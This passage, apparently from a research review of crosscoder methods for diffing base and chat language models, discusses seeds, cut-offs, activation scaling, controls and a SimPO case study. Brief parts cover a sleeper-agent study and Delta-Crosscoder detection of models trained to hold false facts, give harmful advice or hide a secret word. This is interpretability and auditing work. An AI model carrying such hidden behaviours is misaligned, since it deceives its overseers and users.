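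Removing the duplicates afterwards is difficult, partly because SAE training is random, as Lindsey and colleagues point out. Feature directions also drift from layer to layer, even where the decoder vectors stay long. If a feature's direction turned steadily by 20 degrees per layer, its cosine similarity with the original direction would be 0.94 after one layer, 0.77 after two and 0.50 after three. With a matching threshold of 0.7, a researcher who compared only every third layer would count the same feature again each time. Matching latents across layers by whether they fire on the same tokens is safer, and is also how a multi-layer crosscoder identifies them.

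One crosscoder trained on several layers of both models would avoid the matching step. Each latent would have two decoder vectors per layer, and a feature that persisted across layers could take up a single dictionary entry. Such a design is feasible, since Lindsey and colleagues trained a three-model crosscoder with 30 decoder vectors per latent. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-wise Model Diffing* (2025) used a crosscoder across all layers of a 33-million-parameter model to study a sleeper agent.

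This design requires a new counting rule, because a latent can be chat-only at one layer and shared at another. In the summary example, the base decoder might have length 0 after 14 blocks and length 1 after 17, while the chat decoder has length 1 at both. The relative norm difference is then 1 at the first layer and 0.5 at the second. Computed from the summed lengths, it is 0.75, so the latent would belong to no class. A latent that scores at least 0.9 at every layer where its chat decoder has substantial length is a better candidate for a feature new to the whole model.

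### Ready-made dictionaries for every layer

Training a crosscoder at every layer takes a lot of compute, but some open releases already cover every layer with SAEs. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) does this for the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its model card lists chat-model SAEs only for the 9B model, at layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42. For Gemma 2 2B, a researcher could still use the base model's SAEs at every layer to run the test of reuse that Lindsey and colleagues describe, but the test would miss directions that those SAEs don't contain.

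The newer release is better suited to comparing base and chat models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for all layers of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions (*gemma scope 2 4b it*). A researcher could look for latents in a chat SAE that have no close match in the base SAE at the same layer. But unless the two SAEs started from the same weights, many of the unmatched latents would result from different random seeds rather than from chat training.

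*Gemma Scope 2* also includes crosscoders, but each one combines four layers of a single model, so it cannot provide a relative norm difference between the base and chat models.

Applying Latent Scaling to the chat SAEs, as Dumas and colleagues did with their own SAE, is probably the way to get a count for every layer with the least compute. It requires running both models on the same text and computing one ratio per latent, but no dictionary training. Minder and colleagues estimate that computing the scaling factors for one crosscoder takes six hours on an H100 graphics processor, so four layers would take about a day if each took a similar time. The resulting counts could be compared with one another, but not with the 134 from a crosscoder. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the release also includes SAEs with a wider range of dictionary sizes and L0 values at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85%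 of each model's depth. Counts from these SAEs would show whether the ranking of the layers stays the same when those settings change.

*Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, an individual developer's project, is publishing SAEs for the layers of the chat version of a newer model, Gemma 4 E2B, as each SAE finishes training. The lack of base-model SAEs is not an obstacle, because Latent Scaling needs a dictionary only for the chat model.

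### What a layer sweep should hold fixed

The models, text, chat format, dictionary size, amount of training and set of seeds should be the same at every layer. With BatchTopK, $k$ should also stay the same in the main comparison. With an L1 penalty, the researcher has to adjust the coefficient at each layer to reach the same L0.

Using the same L1 coefficient at every layer would also distort the comparison if activations were larger at some layers. In the earlier shrinkage example, a concept of size 1 in the chat model was counted as chat-only if it was at most 36% as strong in the base model. If all activations were twice as large, this limit would fall to 28%, which could lower the count of chat-only features. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations separately in their multi-layer crosscoder.

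Crosscoders with equal sparsity can differ in reconstruction quality. If a crosscoder explains 90% of the variance at one layer and 75% at another, the second may have fewer chat-only latents simply because it leaves more of the chat model unexplained. Repeating the sweep with $k$ adjusted to equalize the explained variance would test for this. If the ranking of the layers changes, the ranking depends on whether the researcher matched the dictionaries by sparsity or by explained variance.

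Even a crosscoder that explains most of the variance in both models can capture none of the difference between them. Suppose a crosscoder reconstructs the base activations perfectly and uses the same reconstruction for the chat model. If the difference between the models has 10% as much variance as the chat activations, the crosscoder explains 100% of the variance in the base model and 90% in the chat model. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma explains less of both, at 88% and 87%.

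A better check is to measure how well the crosscoder reconstructs the difference itself. With $\delta = h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$, $\hat{\delta} = \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}}$ and $\bar{\delta}$ for the average difference, the explained share is

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert \delta - \hat{\delta} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta - \bar{\delta} \rVert^2}$$

where the sums run over tokens. The imagined crosscoder scores zero or less. Layers with similar scores are much safer to compare, and a low score at one layer is a warning that its count is probably incomplete.

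For Gemma 2 2B, a reasonable first sweep would train crosscoders on the activations after 7, 14, 17 and 22 blocks, close to the four depths that *Gemma Scope 2* covers most thoroughly. Training three seeds at each depth would take about 120 hours on an A100, at the 10 hours per crosscoder that Minder and colleagues estimate. The runs at 14 blocks would also provide a margin of error for the published count, which has none.

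## Choosing the model pair, the text and the preprocessing

The BatchTopK counts are 134 for Gemma 2 2B, 97 for Llama 3.1 8B and 17 for Llama 3.2 1B. They don't show that Google's chat training adds more features than Meta's, because the two Llama counts differ by a factor of 5.7, while the counts for Gemma and the larger Llama differ by a factor of only 1.4. The three crosscoders also differ in several settings that can change a count.

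### Gemma against Llama

The table compares the three crosscoders, all by Minder and colleagues. The Llama dictionary sizes are the estimates given earlier.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation dimensions | 2,304 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Dictionary size | 73,728 | about 131,072 | about 65,536 |
| Active latents per token ($k$) | 100 | 200, lowered from 1,000 | 100 |
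| Starting decoder length | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Markers between turns | official | partly replaced | partly replaced |
| Variance explained | 87.6% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Chat-only latents | 134 | 97 | 17 |
| Scaling ratio below 0.2 | 301 | 382 | 137 |
| Scaling ratio below 0.6 | 2,035 | 2,073 | 1,109 |
| Scaling ratio below 0.8 | 3,269 | 2,848 | 1,990 |

Whether Gemma or Llama 3.1 8B ranks higher depends on the test. Gemma ranks higher by decoder length and at a scaling threshold of 0.8, while Llama ranks higher at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6. The Llama ratios are less certain because Minder and colleagues computed them on 10 million tokens instead of 50 million. For latents that rarely fire, a smaller sample can push a ratio below 0.2 by chance.

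Llama 3.2 1B is a better match for Gemma because it has the same $k$, the same training pipeline and probably a dictionary of similar size. Gemma has 7.9 times as many chat-only latents, but only 2.2 times as many latents with a scaling ratio below 0.2 and 1.6 times as many below 0.8. Much of the 7.9-fold gap therefore comes from where the scores fall relative to the 0.9 cut-off. The smaller gaps could still come from the models themselves or from their different chat formats.

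### The chat template

About 54 of Gemma's 134 chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens. Without them, Gemma would have about 80, fewer than Llama 3.1 8B.

These latents often carry information about the conversation. One activates when a user asks for detailed information, and 93% of its activations are on template tokens. Minder and colleagues found that its activation reached 82 when a user asked for a detailed apple cake recipe, 20 for a "super short" one and zero for a one-sentence one. Another activates after the model has refused a request, with 97% of its activations on template tokens. The chat model seems to gather information about the request at these tokens, just before or after it replies.

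A template token may also produce a chat-only latent simply because the base model has had little or no training on that token, so its activations there may contain nothing that corresponds to the chat model's. The latent would then reflect a real difference between the models, but part of that difference would be that only the chat model has learned the format.

The plain speaker labels in the smaller Gemma replication avoid this problem, because a base model can read them as ordinary text. For Llama, Minder and colleagues replaced the token that opens a speaker label with two line breaks, and replaced both the token that closes the label and the token that ends a turn with four hash signs. This removes differences that come from unfamiliar tokens, but it also marks the end of a label and the end of a turn in the same way. The chat model may also represent a request differently without the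 markers it learned.

A count from either format applies only to that format, and the official template is closer to how people use the chat model.

### Conversations in the training text

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of the text more directly by training a crosscoder on pretraining text with no chat transcripts. The number of model-exclusive latents fell by only about 20%, so most exclusive latents in their comparison didn't depend on having conversations in the crosscoder's training text.

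But their crosscoder used an L1 penalty, so some of its exclusive latents may have been artifacts, which can arise on any text. The loss could be larger for a BatchTopK crosscoder like Gemma's, because the 40% of its chat-only latents that depend mainly on template tokens would almost never fire.

The source of the replies may also affect the count. The Gemma crosscoders were trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose replies come from other chatbots. Minder and colleagues note that these replies are out of distribution for Gemma's chat model. A latent that fires when Gemma begins a typical refusal may therefore have had few training examples. Replies generated by Gemma itself would provide more, but the resulting count would not be comparable with the count of 134.

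### The balance between chat-only and base-only latents

The Claude crosscoders have nearly equal numbers of latents exclusive to each model. The Gemma crosscoders have 2.2 chat-only latents for every base-only one with L1, and 27 with BatchTopK. In the Claude comparisons, the interpretable exclusive latents from both models also fired in similar contexts, such as text about chatbots.

In Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' tests on artificial data, the counts followed the true proportions, which shows that crosscoders don't force the two models' counts to match. Neither removing the chat transcripts nor adding designated shared latents made the counts less equal. The Gemma replication didn't show this balance, so they suspect the balance comes from their own models or training set-up.

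Their remaining explanation is the one described earlier, that the two models use the same concepts at different times and the crosscoder stores each of these as two exclusive latents, one for each model. If $G$ stands for features that really belong to one model and $M$ for features stored as such pairs, the counts are

$$N_{\text{chat}} = G_{\text{chat}} + M, \qquad N_{\text{base}} = G_{\text{base}} + M$$

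A large $M$ makes the two counts similar even if chat training added far more features than it removed. $M$ cannot exceed the smaller count. In Gemma's L1 crosscoder, up to 1,437 of the 3,176 chat-only latents could belong to mirrored pairs, but in the BatchTopK crosscoder the limit is 5 of 134. Minder and colleagues also searched the BatchTopK crosscoder for latents with a score below 0.6 that were nearly parallel to a chat-only latent, and found none. Mirrored pairs therefore account for very few of the 134 latents.

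The balance also changes with the strength of the penalty. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained L1 crosscoders on pairs of activation sets from a single model, Pythia 1.4B. One pair came from two different layers, and the other came from a single layer, about halfway through training and at the end. They called a latent exclusive if one of its two decoder vectors had more than 90% of their summed length. The table shows the percentage of the dictionary's 8,192 latents that were exclusive to each set.

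| Pair | L1 coefficient | L0 | Only in the first | Only in the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 12 and 16 | 0.001 | 2,708 | 7.27% | 20.75% |
| | 0.003 | 620 | 0.06% | 7.11% |
| | 0.010 | 63 | 0.02% | 1.07% |
| Halfway and final | 0.001 | 2,433 | 13.43% | 0.64% |
| | 0.003 | 756 | 0.15% | 0.08% |
| | 0.010 | 73 | 0.10% | 0.02% |

For the two training stages, the ratio between the sides falls from 21 to about 2 and then rises to 5. Each row comes from one seed, and 0.02% is only two latents, so the last ratios are very rough.

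The table also shows that the count of exclusive latents fell steeply as the L1 coefficient rose, although an L0 in the thousands is far outside the range that researchers normally use.

### Differences in activation size

Minder and colleagues found that Gemma's chat model has larger activations than the base model, which shifts the scores towards the chat end. Suppose every chat activation is $g$ times as long as it would be on the base model's scale. A concept that is equally important in both models then has a relative norm difference of

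$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{1}{2g}$$

instead of 0.5. After correction for size, the 20% limit on a chat-only latent's base decoder becomes $20\% \times g$, while the corresponding limit for base-only latents becomes $20\% / g$. With $g = 1.25$, the two limits are 25% and 16%, so the same score is more lenient on the chat side.

Minder and colleagues list scores and ranks for some of the 134 latents, so readers can estimate how many would remain after dividing the chat decoders by $g$.

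| Size of chat activations relative to base ($g$) | Score of an equally important concept | Chat-only latents left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 134 |
| 1.05 | 0.52 | 93–121 |
| 1.10 | 0.55 | 50–92 |
| 1.25 | 0.60 | 24–41 |

They don't give a value for $g$. It is probably below 1.25, because 85% of the latents score between 0.4 and 0.6. Even a 10% difference in size would remove between a third and two thirds of the chat-only latents and account for some of the imbalance between 134 and 5. Latent Scaling does not correct for this, because its ratio of base to chat also falls by a factor of $g$.

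Rescaling both models' activations before training also removes a bias towards chat latents. Without it, if the chat activations are $g$ times larger, a latent that improves the chat reconstruction lowers the total error more than an equally useful latent for the base model. The difference is a factor of $g^2$ with a squared error and about $g$ with the unsquared error that Minder and colleagues use. Correcting the decoder lengths after training can't recover base latents that were never learned.

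A sensible approach is to equalize the average activation size across the two models and leave differences between individual concepts alone. Each block in Gemma and Llama rescales its input before using it, so a uniform increase in size has little effect on the rescaled input. Differences between concepts could be a real effect of chat training, which may have strengthened some of them.

Separate rescaling may have contributed to the count of 3 chat-only latents in caiovicentino1's Gemma run. But caiovicentino1 doesn't define the class boundaries, so this count doesn't show a failure to replicate the original 134. The formula alone could explain the difference, because only three or four of the original 134 latents would pass a rule that required the chat decoder to have 90% of the summed length.

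### The first token and massive activations

In some models, a few activation dimensions take enormous values at a few positions, often the first token. These *massive activations* can make a single direction account for most of the variance in a layer. Delisle and Tan measured that direction's share of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, including the layer that the Gemma crosscoders use. The share was 78% for Gemma 2 2B and 97% for Llama 3.1 8B.

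A dictionary can reconstruct this dominant direction with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. For example, two latents at 45 degrees on either side can rebuild a component of length 1 if each fires with a strength of 0.71. TopK limits only the number of active latents, so either solution works as long as the limit isn't reached, and different seeds produce different sets of latents. An L1 penalty favours the single latent because its strength is 1, while the strengths of the pair add up to 1.41.

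Delisle and Tan trained TopK crosscoders on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia 1.4B, with three seeds for each pair. They ranked latents by how much removing each one increased the reconstruction error, then measured how many of the top 50 had a close match under another seed. They repeated this with the dominant direction removed before training and added back afterwards.

| Pair | Top 50, standard | Top 50, each set rescaled separately | Top 50, direction removed | All latents, standard |
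|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies | 2.7% | 2.0% | 91.3% | 66.8% |
| One copy with the direction doubled | 3.7% | 2.0% | 83.0% | 60.4% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 93.0% | 72.7% |
| Halfway and final | 2.7% | 2.0% | 93.0% | 69.7% |

Neither rescaling the two sets separately nor removing a random direction helped. Removing the dominant direction made the top latents repeatable but barely changed the match rate for the whole dictionary. It also reduced the unexplained variance in all other directions by about a fifth to a third.

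These results don't show whether massive activations change a count of chat-only latents, because none of the pairs compares a base model with its chat version and the TopK crosscoders had no exclusive latents for any pair. The direct effect on the count seems limited, since a latent exactly along the doubled direction in the doubled copy would have a relative norm difference of 0.75, which falls in no class. The problem is greater for someone who picks the most important latents and tries to explain them, because those latents may differ with every seed.

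Massive activations can also make reconstruction look better than it is. If the dictionary rebuilds the dominant direction almost perfectly and that direction has a share $w$ of the variance, then

$$\text{unexplained share of everything else} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share of the total}}{1-w}$$

If the first token accounts for 97% of the total variance, as in Llama, a dictionary that explains 99% of the total could still leave a third of the variance from the other tokens unexplained. Minder and colleagues' crosscoders for Llama 3.1 8B explain only 77% and 82% of the variance, so the first token was probably excluded or had little weight.

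Leaving out the first token is often enough. On Llama, this reduces the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% if the text begins with the model's special start token. Without the start token, the share is still 91% after the first ordinary token is removed. On Gemma, leaving out all special tokens reduces the share from 77% to 15%, but in chat data this could also remove the template tokens on which many chat-only latents fire. Removing only the start token is safer for chat data, and both the smaller Gemma replication and caiovicentino1 did this.

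### Dead latents

Dead latents shrink the usable dictionary and can also inflate the count of shared latents. Minder and colleagues start each latent with the same decoder vector for both models, so a latent that never fires and receives no other training keeps a relative norm difference of 0.5 and looks shared. Researchers should therefore remove dead latents before classifying the rest.

The number of dead latents also depends on the model pair. Kassem and colleagues trained several BatchTopK crosscoders with 17,920 latents and counted a latent as dead if it had not fired for 10 million tokens.

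| Model pair | Dead at $k = 200$ | Dead at $k = 400$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained on number sequences | 8.3% | 57.8% |
| Qwen, trained on bad advice about extreme sports | 13.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemma, trained for a word-guessing game | 20.4% | 12.0% |

Doubling $k$ left far more latents dead in the two Qwen pairs but fewer in the Gemma pair. This complicates the earlier evidence that a small $k$ leaves more of a dictionary unused. Two model pairs with the same dictionary size and $k$ can have different numbers of live latents.

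### Why zero does not mean no change

Minder and colleagues found no latents exclusive to the further-trained model in the BatchTopK crosscoders for their medical and reasoning pairs. However, 13 latents in the medical crosscoder have a scaling ratio below 0.2, and 55 have one below 0.4. In the reasoning crosscoder, no latents have a ratio below 0.2, and 2 have one below 0.4.

To score as chat-only, a concept must be at least five times as strong in the tuned model. If medical training makes an existing concept three times as strong, it scores only 0.83. Narrow training may often have this effect, since both models already represent many medical concepts. BatchTopK also tends to produce shared latents, which makes a count of zero chat-only latents even more likely.

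Using TopK crosscoders, Delisle and Tan found no exclusive latents between layers 12 and 16 of Pythia, although four blocks of computation separate them. They also found none between the halfway point and the end of training, or between two identical copies. A test that gives zero in all three cases can't distinguish a changed model from an unchanged one.

Comparing identical models is still useful because it shows whether the method produces false differences. Fujisawa and Kondo trained 12 crosscoders on identical activation pairs and found no variant-specific latents in any of them. When a pair of models has a count of zero, the spread of all the scores can be more informative than the count, since a wider spread than identical models produce would be a sign of change even if no latent reaches 0.9.

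### What Delta-Crosscoder finds after narrow training

Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder, published in March 2026, to find small changes that an ordinary crosscoder overlooks. It reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and gives them a larger budget of active places. An extra loss term then trains only the remaining latents, $N$, to reconstruct the difference between the two models' activations:

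$$L_\Delta = \Big\lVert \left(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{original}}\right) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j \left(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{original}}\right) \Big\rVert^2$$

They also changed the training text to make the differences easier to find. They sampled 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half of them and the tuned model the other half, and then ran both models on all the answers. This gives the crosscoder many examples of the replies that the further training changed.

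They tested the method on ten models with narrow extra training, including models that believed false facts, gave harmful advice or hid a secret word. For each model, they took the three most skewed latents, added or subtracted their decoder vectors during generation, and examined the text on which the latents fired most strongly. They report finding a latent tied to the trained behaviour in all ten models. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with a $k$ of 200 succeeded on four models according to their summary, but they name five elsewhere. One with a $k$ of 400 succeeded on four. A version with designated shared latents succeeded on six.

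The score of ten out of ten is somewhat generous because it includes the model trained to prefer cats, where the effects on unrelated prompts were weak and inconsistent. In most models, only the top-ranked of the three candidate latents had a systematic effect. But the method produced no similar candidates for two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, where the shares of the summed decoder length all lay between 0.492 and 0.506.

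The latents that control the behaviour can score close to the middle of the relative norm scale. In a test without the fine-tuning data, Kassem and colleagues report a share of 52.5, evidently a percentage, for the most extreme latent, and say this is comparable to the result with the data. One decoder is then about 90% as long as the other, and the relative norm difference is about 0.55, so the latent counts as shared under the usual rule.

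Much of the change was in the decoders' directions. The cosine similarity between a latent's two decoder vectors was typically about 0.2. If the vectors have lengths 1 and 0.9, their difference has length 1.2, which is longer than either. Such a latent can contribute a lot to the difference between the models without adding to a count based on decoder length.

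## Designing a comparison that can support a conclusion

Every setting covered so far can change the count of chat-only latents, so a researcher should decide before training which claim the count has to support. Three claims are common, and each needs different runs.

| Claim | Runs | Tests of individual latents | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This feature is new in the chat model" | One setting, at least five seeds | Latent Scaling and a causal test in every run | The latent returns in nearly every run and passes both tests |
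| "Chat training adds few features" | A grid of dictionary sizes and L0 values, several seeds each | Latent Scaling, plus a check on how many known features the crosscoder misses | The count stays low across the grid and levels off at the large end |
| "Model A gained more features than model B" | The same settings for both, at least four seeds each | Latent Scaling | Every count for A exceeds every count for B, at any reasonable cut-off |

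### Writing down the claim and the counting rule

A useful claim specifies the model pair, the layer and the chat format, and it could turn out to be false. For example, "chat training adds fewer than 500 chat-specific latents to Gemma 2 2B after 14 blocks" is specific enough to test, unlike "chat training adds few features."

The counting rule covers the score's formula, its cut-off, the Latent Scaling thresholds, the definition of a dead latent and any rescaling. The researcher should fix all of these before seeing the counts, because the BatchTopK dictionary for Gemma can yield counts from 134 to 3,269 depending on the rule. A researcher with no basis for a cut-off can choose one on a pilot run and leave that run out of the results. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* refits its cut-offs for every run, so two runs can get different counts just because the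 cut-offs moved.

A loose rule can also weaken a comparison between models. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares an ordinary ("dense") language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. It reports 3,226 latents exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, and concludes that the latter learns far fewer unique features. The cut-offs are relative norm differences of 0.7 and 0.3, so a latent can count as exclusive when its shorter decoder is up to 60% as long as its longer one. The scores form no clear clusters, so a stricter cut-off could change both counts considerably. A gap this large may well remain under a stricter cut-off, but the evidence comes from one reported crosscoder.

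### One setting at a time, or a full grid

Changing one setting at a time from a central choice is cheaper than a full grid. With three dictionary sizes and three L0 values, it takes five settings instead of nine. These invented counts show what it can miss:

| Dictionary size | L0 of 50 | L0 of 100 | L0 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | 90 | 100 | 105 |
| 73,728 | 95 | 134 | 150 |
| 147,456 | 85 | 145 | 260 |

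A researcher who started from the central setting and varied one factor at a time would count 100, 134 and 145 new features as the dictionary grows, and 95, 134 and 150 as L0 rises. Both series seem to level off at about 150, but the largest dictionary with the highest L0 has 260. This pattern is plausible, since larger dictionaries tend to need a higher L0. Supporting a claim that chat training adds few features therefore requires counts for every combination of dictionary size and L0 in the grid.

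A comparison that changes two settings together without a grid can't separate their effects. Peng and colleagues doubled $k$ when they enlarged their SAE to 32,768 latents, so we can't tell how much of the fall in seed matches came from size.

Some findings stay the same across dictionary sizes even if the count of new features does not. Kassem and colleagues report comparable performance for dictionaries with 5 and 32 latents per activation dimension. They were trying to find latents that control a trained behaviour, so their result is little evidence of how many latents there are.

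A low count is also evidence of few new features only if the crosscoder would have found more had they existed. A researcher could test this by adding 50 artificial directions to the chat activations, with strengths and frequencies like those of real chat-only latents, and retraining the crosscoder. If only 20 appeared as chat-only latents, the crosscoder would be missing 60% of such features, and a count of 134 could mean that about 335 exist. Mishra-Sharma et al. and Jiralerspong and Bricken planted known features in wholly artificial activations, but planting them in Gemma's own activations would give a recovery rate for the actual comparison.

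### How many seeds

Suppose three seeds give counts of 110, 134 and 160 (again invented). The mean is 135 and the standard deviation $s$ is 25. For $n$ runs, the 95% interval for the average count over all possible seeds is

$$\bar{N} \pm t_{n-1} \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = 134.7 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{25.0}{\sqrt{3}}$$

or about 73 to 197. The factor $t_{n-1}$ is large because three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. The next table shows what more seeds would achieve if the mean and standard deviation stayed the same.

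| Seeds | Factor | Interval for the average count | Range for one further run | Training time (A100-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 73–197 | 10–259 | 30 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 104–166 | 59–211 | 50 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 117–153 | 75–194 | 100 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 123–146 | 81–188 | 200 |

Going from three seeds to five halves the confidence interval for the mean count, so the two extra seeds are well worth running. Going from 10 to 20 narrows it by only a third. Someone else's single-run count should be judged against the predicted range for one further run, which stays wide however many seeds the researcher adds.

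Three seeds per model are too few to show that model A gained more than model B, even if the ranges don't overlap. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of these splits put the three highest values in one group. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which compares two training methods with three seeds each, points out that an exact rank test therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.10. With four seeds per model, the lowest possible p-value is 0.03.

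A claim about one feature depends on how often it reappears across runs. If a latent appears in all three runs, its true rate of reappearance could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. This lower limit rises to 55% if it appears in five out of five runs, and to 74% for ten out of ten.

### Testing the latents themselves

A clear description doesn't show that a latent matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews experiments with dictionaries whose random parameters stay frozen during training. These dictionaries can score well on some common quality measures, although little about their directions comes from the model. They did much worse than trained dictionaries in a test of control over behaviour that involved changing how the model identifies who receives something in a sentence.

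Such a test on a chat-only latent adds the latent's decoder vector to the chat model's activations, or subtracts it, and checks whether behaviour changes as the description predicts. Minder and colleagues scaled each vector by the latent's highest observed activation. That strength was enough in the earlier cheese example, but a latent for stereotypes needed five times as much, which is far outside its normal range and could disturb the model in other ways. Repeating the test with random vectors of equal length would show how much of the effect comes from strength alone.

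Researchers should also add the vector to the base model. If the base model then shows the behaviour too, as in the earlier oven example, only what the earlier layers produce is new. When a language model judges the results, a person should check a sample, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did with 25 ratings.

Random controls need repeats as well. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed randomly chosen attention heads (parts that move information between tokens) as a control for removing selected ones. In Pythia 1B, the original random choice gave a value of 36%, against 4% for the intact model. Eight other random choices averaged 8%, and none exceeded 28%. In OLMo 1B, the original choice was typical, so a single random control can be fine or badly misleading.

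### What a sweep costs

Training every combination of three dictionary sizes, three L0 values and three seeds takes 27 runs. Minder and colleagues estimate 10 A100-hours per run for Gemma 2 2B, so training would take 270 A100-hours. Latent Scaling adds 6 H100-hours per run, or 162 in total, and collecting the activations of both models adds another 16 for the whole grid. Minder and colleagues estimate that all the experiments in their paper took about 180 GPU-hours.

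The 10-hour figure is for a dictionary of 73,728 latents. If the other dictionaries are half and twice that size, and training time grows in proportion, the nine runs at each size take 45, 90 and 180 hours, or 315 in total. The runs take two and a half to three times as long for Llama 3.1 8B.

A smaller design uses one seed at each of the nine settings, plus two more at the centre and two more at the largest dictionary with the highest L0, for 13 runs in total. The repeated runs give a rough estimate of seed variation where it matters most. Applying that estimate to the other settings assumes they vary about as much.

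### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison whose right answer is zero or close to it. The simplest compares a model with itself. Both sides have identical activations, so there should be no chat-only or base-only latents, and every live latent should score close to 0.5.

An L1 crosscoder may fail this control because its loss is the same whether it represents a concept with one shared latent or with two latents, one for each side (Latent Decoupling). Complete Shrinkage cannot cause the failure, since every concept is equally strong on both sides. The number of exclusive latents would therefore measure only Latent Decoupling.

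The control can also succeed for the wrong reason. Minder and colleagues start each latent with the same weights for both models. If the activations are also identical, every training step changes both decoder vectors by the same amount, apart from rounding errors, so they stay equal whatever the penalty. A meaningful control needs different starting vectors for the two sides, and the main runs should then use different starting vectors too.

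Fujisawa and Kondo, Delisle and Tan, and Kassem and colleagues have all compared a model with itself and found no exclusive latents or candidates. Nobody seems to have published this control for an L1 crosscoder on Gemma or Llama, where it would be most informative.

A more demanding control compares the base model with a copy trained further on ordinary web text. This should yield few exclusive latents, though not necessarily zero, and none of them should concern chat. The result is a baseline for how many exclusive latents any further training produces, and the chat model's count has to exceed this baseline by more than the variation between seeds. The extra training should change the activations about as much as chat training does, because otherwise a low count may only mean that the copy barely changed.

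The nearest published example is Delisle and Tan's comparison of Pythia halfway through training and at the end. They found no exclusive latents with TopK and many with a weak L1 penalty, though the L1 result came only at an unusually high L0. The choice of method can therefore change how much ordinary training seems to remove.

Chat training has its own random seed, which matters for any claim about a company's training method. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) found a concept similarity of about 0.89 between two image models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and about 0.80 between models with different pretraining. Outsiders could run this control on a small model, though few can repeat Google's chat training.

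Researchers who train a separate SAE on each model need a baseline for how many latents match when only the seed differs. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which compares models before and after some of their weights are removed, reports that only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents matched between two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. So if 97% of a chat model's latents have no match in the base model's SAE, chat training may not be the reason.

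### What SimPO changed in Gemma 2 9B

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) use counts of latents to explain differences between Google's Gemma 2 9B chat model and a copy trained further with SimPO, a method that teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. They report that SimPO increased safety mechanisms by 32.8%, linguistic capabilities by 43.8% and instruction following by 151.7%, and reduced self-reference by 44.1% and hallucination detection by 68.5%.

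The paper's crosscoders use BatchTopK with 114,688 latents and a $k$ of 100. They were trained on layer 20 with 200 million tokens of web text and chats. The paper describes one crosscoder per model pair and mentions no repeat runs with different seeds.

The direct comparison of the two chat models found no latents exclusive to either. The researchers then compared each chat model with the base model and used Latent Scaling to select 113 latents for Google's version and 92 for the SimPO version, but they don't state the thresholds. Claude 3 Opus described each latent and sorted the descriptions into 30 categories within seven classes. To report changes, the researchers compared each category's share of one version's selected latents with its share of the other's.

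The published shares fit whole numbers of latents out of 112 and 89, slightly fewer than the lists contain. Working backwards gives these counts:

| Category or class | Google's version (of 112) | SimPO version (of 89) | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Model self-reference | 9 | 4 | −44.1% |
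| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

The 32.8% increase in safety mechanisms amounts to one additional latent. Most of the percentage comes from the shorter SimPO list, since any category with the same number of latents in both lists would appear to grow by 26%. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p-values above 0.3 for all five rows. Even this test understates the uncertainty, because it treats the latents as independent and ignores variation between seeds. One run might also represent a behaviour with one latent and another run with several, which alone could change a count from two to four.

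Boughorbel and colleagues add a comparison with DPO, another preference-training method, to show that their approach generalizes. This added comparison uses the same list for Google's version, so anything unusual about that one run affects both comparisons.

They also think a decline in code and mathematics latents shows up in LMArena, a public ranking based on people's votes between anonymous answers. After correction for style, SimPO's mathematics score did fall by 12 points, but its coding score rose by 6.

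The percentages can describe the contents of two lists from two training runs and suggest what to test next, but they cannot show that SimPO strengthened safety mechanisms or removed hallucination detection. The direct comparison found no latent that was nearly absent from the SimPO version, which is evidence against the claim that hallucination detection was removed, although BatchTopK's bias towards shared latents weakens this evidence. The researchers caution that their analysis cannot establish what caused the differences in performance.

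Researchers could check the claim about hallucination detection with little compute by using Latent Scaling to measure how much of the four latents from Google's version is present in the SimPO version's activations. If the ratios are close to 1, SimPO left those latents in place. Repeating the full study with four seeds would require eight crosscoders. If each takes about as much compute as one for Llama 3.1 8B, training all eight would take 200 to 240 A100-hours. Even then, categories with one to four latents might be too small to compare.

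### Alternatives to a single count

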